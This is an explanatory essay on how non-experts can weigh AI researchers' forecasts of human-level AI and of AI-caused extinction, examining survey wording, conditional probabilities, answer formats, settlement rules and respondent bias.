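# What an outsider should infer when AI experts give extreme outcomes a real chance

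## The outsider's problem and the forecasts as they stand

A forecast of human-level artificial intelligence estimates when, if ever, machines will be able to do most or all of the work that people do. This target is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, though each survey defines it differently. Researchers have collected such forecasts since the early 1970s, and today they come from surveys of scientists, standing panels of forecasters, prediction websites and small research groups. Many give a real probability to outcomes far outside ordinary experience, such as human-level AI within a few years or a catastrophe caused by AI on the scale of human extinction. Most people who read these figures are outsiders, meaning they cannot assess the technical arguments about AI progress on their own, but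 they still have to decide how much to believe the forecasts.

A typical figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports their combined estimate that, if science continues undisrupted, there is a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the group's term for unaided machines that do every possible task better and more cheaply than human workers. (The January 2024 preprint listed its authors in a different order, so the survey is also cited as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).)

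A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 implies a 90% chance that it won't arrive by then, so an outsider shouldn't conclude that researchers expect it. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that won't prove the figure wrong, because a 10% forecast implies that outcome nine times out of ten. To conclude that there is a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, an outsider also needs a reason to trust the researchers' estimate.

### Credence, odds and evidence

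A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. "Experts say 10%" summarises many experts' differing credences, while "the chance is 10%" states an outsider's own credence, based on everything they know. An outsider can adopt the experts' figure directly if the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that the things to which they give 10% happen about one time in ten, and if the outsider has no other information that matters. Anyone can check a weather service's calibration against thousands of days, but nobody can do the same for AGI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts (forecasts whose outcome is known) among the field's basic weaknesses.

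So the survey figure is better treated as evidence, and a simple rule gives how much evidence should change a credence. The rule uses odds, the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence as how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false.

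Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance of rain this afternoon, and then a colleague walks in with an umbrella. She carries it on 60% of wet days and 15% of dry days. She is therefore four times as likely to carry it if rain is coming, so the Bayes factor is 4. This raises the odds of rain from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, or a 50% chance. If she carried an umbrella every day, the factor would be 1 and seeing it should not change the observer's estimate. Even if the colleague is certain of rain, the observer still ends up at 50%, because the colleague's certainty matters only as far as it tracks the weather.

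The survey's 10% is evidence in the same way as the umbrella. How far it should move an outsider depends on how much more likely researchers are to give such an answer if HLMI will arrive by 2027 than if it won't. If they would give similar answers either way, out of enthusiasm for their field or because round numbers come easily, that ratio is close to 1 and the outsider should barely move. The direction also depends on the outsider's starting estimate. For someone who had thought HLMI by 2027 was an even bet, a figure as low as 10% from people in the field may well be evidence against it. These questions are as much about how researchers form and report opinions as about what machines can do, so an outsider can make some progress on them.

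### Live possibilities, and two that need separating

An outsider often doesn't need an exact credence, only to know whether an outcome is a live possibility. An outcome is live if it has enough credence that a person has to include it in their reasoning, inquiry or plans. How much is enough depends on the stakes. A householder who puts the chance of a serious fire this year well below 1% still buys insurance, but reasonably ignores many likelier events that matter less. So someone can believe that HLMI will probably not arrive by 2027 and still treat its arrival by then as a live possibility.

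The surveys ask separately about two extreme possibilities that news reports tend to conflate: very early human-level AI and catastrophe caused by AI. In the 2023 round, Sandkühler and colleagues found that somewhere between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how AI Impacts asked, put the risk of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of human extinction at 10% or more. AI Impacts collected its next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the median answer to the general question about such outcomes was 10%, up from 5% a year before, and the mean was 18.3%. Neither number is a probability of extinction alone, because the question also covered similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment.

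A person can consistently expect HLMI soon and expect it to go well, or expect it late and expect it to go badly. Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

The evidence about forecasters also applies differently to forecasts of arrival and forecasts of extinction. At the end of 2027, people can check a forecast of arrival by seeing whether machines do every task better than humans, and before then they can check the same forecasters' predictions of smaller milestones. A forecast of extinction has no earlier cases to check against, and no one would be alive to score it if it came true. Whether it comes true also depends on what companies and governments do in the meantime, partly in response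 to the forecasts themselves.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the outsider's problem its best-known form, the "novice/2-expert problem", in *Experts* (Goldman 2001). He asks whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one of two putative experts who contradict each other, when the layperson has no opinions on the subject firm enough to judge them by and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman rejects as too strong the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight, which helps her judge his testimony. Similarly, a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

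Goldman lists five places where a novice might find reasons of this kind:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including the credentials that the experts have earned;
4. evidence about the experts' interests and biases on the question;
5. the experts' track records.

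The experts' arguments are hard for an outsider to judge directly. Much of what an expert asserts is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that it belongs to the specialty and a novice cannot check whether it is true or how well it supports the conclusion. But a novice can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never does the same in return, that is a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has more expertise. Quickness and polish are much weaker signs, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness has them too. For example, an outsider who cannot follow a mathematical model of AI progress can still notice whether its makers have answered the main objection to it.

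Agreement can mislead when people did not form their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add no evidence to his word. Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental. A field with a common blind spot would presumably certify people who share it.

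An outsider needs some technical knowledge even to use interests and track records, which are attractive sources of evidence about AI forecasters because they seem to require none. To judge whether a financial stake has biased a forecaster, or whether success at predicting elections carries over to predicting technology, the outsider must already have some idea of how the forecasts are made. The five sources can make an outsider's trust better informed, but not as well informed as an expert's judgement.

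Forecasts of AI also differ from Goldman's case in a way that helps the outsider. His experts make incompatible claims, so the novice cannot accept both. Forecasters who say 10% and 40% disagree by degree, and the outsider can choose a probability between the two or outside that range.

### Fifty years of asking

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces his figures: 0% chose five years, 1% ten, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. Those who chose twenty years, or 1992, were wrong. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought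 it substantial. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, asked participants when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040 to machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom also repeated an old complaint that such predictions cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when they are made. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern. Portfolio lists the years by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the answers from December 2024. The distance to the target shrank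 from 45 years to 18 over eight years, so researchers have changed their minds and not simply pushed the date back each year. This doesn't show that the new forecasts are more accurate. Sarma and colleagues see movement in the same direction in prediction markets and in models that extrapolate computing power. They think this consistency strengthens the signal, but warn that all the methods have significant limitations.

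### The forecasts in late 2026

The main current forecasts come from the AI Impacts survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and Metaculus. The AI Impacts survey is the largest poll of researchers, but its newest answers were more than 18 months old when published. LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly questions domain experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the timeline figures from LEAP's eighth wave, of April and May 2026. For Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, Sarma and colleagues give only a rough figure, in a text that language models drafted and RAND's researchers checked.

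The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts of AI milestones every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the same idea for research, in that the company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasts for the last two milestones come from the newest release, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026).

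| Forecasters | Date of answers | Target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation becomes automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus users (Sarma and colleagues) | Early 2026 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI, with set capability thresholds | About five years from 2025 |
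| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists: AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
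| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The LEAP rows are easy to misread. The year 2050 is the experts' median on the assumption that AGI comes before 2100 at all, and they put only 80% on that. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. (Roughly, because the panel's median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.)

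The AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028 is far higher than that 20% by 2039, and for a much earlier date. Definitions don't fully explain the gap, since a system better than top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, a harder target than LEAP's. Some of the gap may come from LEAP's limit on cost and its requirement that most panelists agree, and some from the half-year between the two sets of answers. Published opinion outside these groups varies just as widely. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the outcome, spoke of AGI in five to ten years. By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). That same month the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează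 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed so quickly that the date of each one matters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before, held with somewhat more confidence. Within three months, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest reason was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had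 given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They published in a hurry and say that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

An outsider can't check METR's estimate, and other experts can check it only in part. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He still accepts the general picture. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Naam rejects much more of the picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Citing data on how OpenAI and Google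 use AI internally, he argues that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is widening. But METR examined Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures, and Naam uses little or no data from it. METR and Naam are therefore reasoning largely from different companies' records.

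## Find out what the forecasters were asked

METR and Naam reach different conclusions partly because they have data on different companies. Forecasts often differ for an even plainer reason, which is that the forecasters answered different questions. An outsider can check this without following the technical arguments, because survey organisers usually publish their wording. The check should also come before any judgement of the forecasters' skill, since an excellent answer to one question may be a poor answer to the one the outsider has in mind. It has five parts:

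1. The event: what has to happen for the forecast to come true?
2. The date: by when, and did the forecaster choose the year or only the probability?
3. The condition: does the forecast assume that something else happens first?
4. The answer format: did the forecaster give a percentage or odds, and next to what examples?
5. Settlement: who will decide whether the event happened, and how?

### The event: every task or every occupation

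The best-known result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey is the 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The surveyed researchers also forecast what looks like almost the same event, but their combined answers for it don't reach 50% until 2116.

The HLMI question was about tasks. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt. HLMI could therefore arrive while most people still have their jobs. The other question was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again had to ignore the advantages of being human and consider only feasibility. The HLMI figure combines the answers of 1,714 people, and 774 answered the question about full automation.

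Occupations seem to consist of tasks. If a machine does everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, it can do the surgeon's job. So HLMI should bring full automation with it, or come close, and full automation by a given year should be about as likely as HLMI by that year, or likelier. The researchers' forecasts run the other way. They give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance only by 2037, and at the 50% mark the gap has grown to 69 years. Something similar has happened in every round of the survey:

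| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio's press report. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it by a year.)

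Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. But the questions also differed in other ways, and their 2024 preprint lists several that might matter.

One possible reason for the gap is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a major war, for example, could reasonably give a later date for full automation. This probably explains part of the gap at most, since many respondents would have to expect severe disruption to produce a difference of seven decades.

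The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Then they had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would happen. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. No such questions came before the HLMI question.

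Respondents may also have misread the question about occupations. After testing the questions, AI Impacts thinks some people may take "occupation" to include physical work in a way that "task" does not, or may answer about adoption despite the instruction not to. The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated don't fit the physical-work explanation very well. They most often named computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), followed by scientists (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

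A third estimate from AI Impacts might help to choose between the two dates. AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the 93 years for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because HLMI requires every area of AI to reach human level, and a typical area could get there long before the slowest one.

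So an outsider who reads that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 should remember that the same survey supports 2116. The gap shows that the researchers' views are much less definite than either year suggests, though it doesn't show that the true date lies between the two.

Even a single publication can define its event in two ways. In its post on LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute sets the threshold for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional in each non-physical occupation, but in a footnote it describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system that outperforms nine accountants in ten may still do worse than the best one, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast something harder.

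Wording matters for catastrophe as well. In 2023 AI Impacts gave nearly everyone a general question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and then gave random groups one of three questions about extinction:

| What AI Impacts asked for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that HLMI, if it ever exists, has an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
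| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, and Grace and colleagues report the same medians from 2022. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of these questions. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. The doubling may not mean much, since 5% and 10% are neighbouring round numbers, but someone who wanted an alarming figure or a reassuring one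 could find it in the same survey.

### The date: choosing the year or choosing the probability

A forecaster can say how probable an event is by a given year, or name the year by which it reaches a given probability. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, call these the probability format and the quantile format. The choice of format makes no difference for someone with settled beliefs. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, she should say "20 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%.

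In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether the form of the question affects forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. Half the respondents estimated the probability that it would arrive within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers put a 50% chance at 2057, and the second group's put it at 2040. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

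To get these figures, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how that person's probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The 10% chance by 2027 is an average, so the typical researcher may not have said 10%. If one respondent in five gave even odds by 2027 and everyone else gave no chance, the average would still be 10%. The nearest year shown to the fixed-years group was usually ten years off, around 2033, so for those people the 2027 figure comes from the fitted curve rather than from an answer they gave. The 10% is therefore less well supported than the 50%, although it bears most directly on very early arrival.

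The change between rounds of the survey is better supported than the dates themselves. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years that AI Impacts got in 2022 by combining both versions. Grace and colleagues also compared only the people who saw fixed probabilities in each year, and found a shift towards earlier dates that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001). The format presumably affected the answers in much the same way in both years, so it can't easily explain why they changed.

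Changing the time limit can make a large disagreement about catastrophe almost disappear. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described how the institute brought together 22 people who were either very concerned or very sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. That set included extinction and also cases in which AI led to the loss of at least half the population and a large drop in wellbeing. Because the event and the date both changed, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Karger thinks the two groups disagree mostly about when AI becomes dangerous. Someone who heard only the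 0.1% might have concluded that the sceptics thought AI was safe.

### The condition: "if it happens at all"

Many AI forecasts depend on an assumption. The AI Impacts forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) assumes that science continues without disruption, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown. An outsider who thinks the assumption may fail needs to lower the probability before using it.

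In LEAP's eighth wave, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that a median probability of 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this in a heading as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread as an overall 50% chance by 2050.

To remove the condition, multiply each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8:

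- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Their conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. (The true date may be slightly earlier. The conditional probability takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%, so it is probably rising faster at the start of the later interval than at the end.) The condition therefore adds about seven years to the date at which the panel considers AGI as likely as not. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of 40% by 2047.

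These results are approximate, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Take three imaginary panelists:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the three people's own probabilities for 2050 is 25%. With other numbers, multiplying could give too low a figure instead. If all the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, the same person would be in the middle each time and the multiplication would be exact. The real panel is probably closer to that than Anna, Ben and Carla are, since people who are confident that AGI will come this century presumably tend to expect it sooner. So 40% by 2050 is a reasonable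 estimate, but it could be off by five points or more.

### The answer format: 5%, or 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which domain experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of global disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The institute also surveyed members of the public, all college graduates, about the same risks. Those asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, asked for odds of "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

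The first answer is 750,000 times the second, whereas answers to the two versions of the AI Impacts question about HLMI differed by a factor of two. A forecast near the middle of the range has limited room to move, but a probability close to zero can shrink by a factor of a thousand and still mean "very unlikely" to the person who gives it. The answer format can therefore affect forecasts of extinction much more than forecasts of HLMI's arrival.

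The experiment changed both the odds format and the list of rare events, so we can't tell from it which mattered. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) proposed both explanations. One said that people usually meet odds in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with elections, so "0.1%" sounds low while "1 in 1,000" sounds high, though they are equal. Another suspected the examples, and suggested separating the two effects by showing some people percentages next to rare events and others odds next to common ones, such as a coin toss.

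The public's answers matter to an outsider mainly if experts are subject to the same effect. In the same comments, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that the effect on participants could still be large. If a change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 10,000, the 3% chance of AI-caused extinction that the tournament's AI experts gave would become about 1 in 330,000.

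Grace and colleagues raise the same worry about their own survey. They think AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them somewhat, and they note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If practice in thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, these respondents should have given lower ones. But they may have thought more about AI risk because it already worried them, in which case their higher estimates would be little evidence of how they would respond to a list of lightning strikes and lottery wins. Only a direct test on experts could settle this, and neither the tournament nor the AI Impacts survey included one.

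Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and he thought the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. An outsider shouldn't conclude that either the public or the researchers truly believe the chance is 1 in 15 million. The odds version of the question pushes answers down, the percentage version may push them up, and neither is clearly more neutral. The researchers' median of 5% is evidence that many of them won't call extinction negligible when asked for a percentage. A calculation that depends on whether the chance is 5%, 0.5% or 0.05% shouldn't rely much on that median.

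### Settlement: who decides what happened

Published measurements can settle some forecasts about AI. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and METR publishes the measurements needed to check it. Nobody publishes a measurement of whether AGI exists, and experts can disagree about whether the same systems qualify. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, about a fifth of the researchers said that AGI already exists. Forecasts of HLMI are even harder to check because AI Impacts asked about feasibility. In 2047, two experts could agree on everything that companies had built and still disagree about what the companies could have built.

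LEAP makes its panel the judge of whether AGI has arrived, so that the question will eventually have a clear answer. Its members therefore forecast a majority opinion about AGI, not AGI itself, and have to predict their colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. A panelist who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive this century, but expects many colleagues to be slow to admit it, might reasonably answer 80%.

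In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could plan and book a family holiday. In the "rapid" one, it could write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks, and develop new cancer cures on its own. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute misreported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of it.

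But the share of votes a panelist expects an outcome to get can differ from the probability she gives it. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. Similarly, a panelist who was certain that progress would not be rapid, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, would have answered 23%. A panelist with ordinary confidence in the panel might think that there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, that 90% of colleagues would recognise it if it happened, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. She would expect an average share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is higher than her own probability. The two numbers are sure to match only if everyone on the panel always votes correctly.

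A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing the question as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, which is neither what the institute had asked nor what the main text claimed. If the people who wrote the question could confuse these readings, some panelists probably did too, especially as the scenarios ran to more than three pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had. A simpler omission was that panelists had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" in 2030 wouldn't imply that AI had cured any cancers, only that the rapid scenario fit better than the other two.

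Members of the institute's staff defended the design after readers pointed out the error. They wanted to reward accurate forecasts, so they needed a result they could score. Since people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, they chose to score forecasts against the panel's collective judgement, which they trust more than any one member's. They also argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn member's own opinion from his view of what others will say. They said the mistake had little effect on the report as a whole because its main findings rested on several kinds of evidence.

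These are fair reasons for asking the question, but the answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. If the institute had also asked panelists directly for their own views, it would have had both a belief to report and a forecast to score. The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That is accurate, but most readers wanted to know how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and they can't work that out because the same 23% could have come from people with very different beliefs.

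## Find out who answered and what they stand to gain

Even a clearly worded question can give a misleading result if the people who answer it are unusual. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. These answers may not reflect the general view inside the companies, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that members of safety teams are over-represented.

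Palisade could have collected much the same figures whether the typical employee thought the chance was 10% or 0.1%. The method of invitation is only one possible cause of this problem. People can also refuse an invitation or drop out halfway, and beliefs about AI affect who becomes an AI researcher.

### Who answers the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from six leading publication venues. In 2023 it reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The response rate was 17% in 2022, when it used only two venues. In December 2024 it received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or about 10%, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

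These response rates are ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but implied a rate of around 10% for invitation lists as long as theirs. The results can still be biased if worried researchers are more likely to respond than unworried ones.

To limit this, AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50 and sent several reminders. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Few sceptics can therefore have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

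Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. The lower response rate in Asia probably made the results slightly less alarming, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

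Demographics are an indirect check on opinions. A better one, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasises, is to look at people with little interest in the subject. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. For those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, the median was 9%. AI safety enthusiasts therefore can't be the reason that the overall median reaches 5%. (One table by Grace and colleagues suggests a much wider gap. It has 71% of the more thoughtful group giving over 10% to an extremely bad outcome, yet they report a median of only 5% for that group on the same question. Both can't be right.)

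Other answers don't look like those of campaigners either. 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, to a large extent or almost entirely. Faster progress would make 39% most optimistic for humanity, while 35% said the same of slower progress.

### Dietterich's refusal

These checks are better at detecting too many worried respondents than too few dismissive ones. Researchers who consider the exercise misguided may not take part, and comparing respondents with one another won't reveal that these researchers are missing.

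Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objects that some require respondents to assume HLMI will eventually exist. He also doubts most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and notes that they don't have to defend their numbers. He would rather see funding for research into each risk. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

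Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. She adds in the FAQ that the survey asked half the respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation before it mentioned extinction. Dietterich's complaint about assuming HLMI is fair for the general question on its long-run effects, but not for the three extinction questions, which don't assume it and had medians at least as high.

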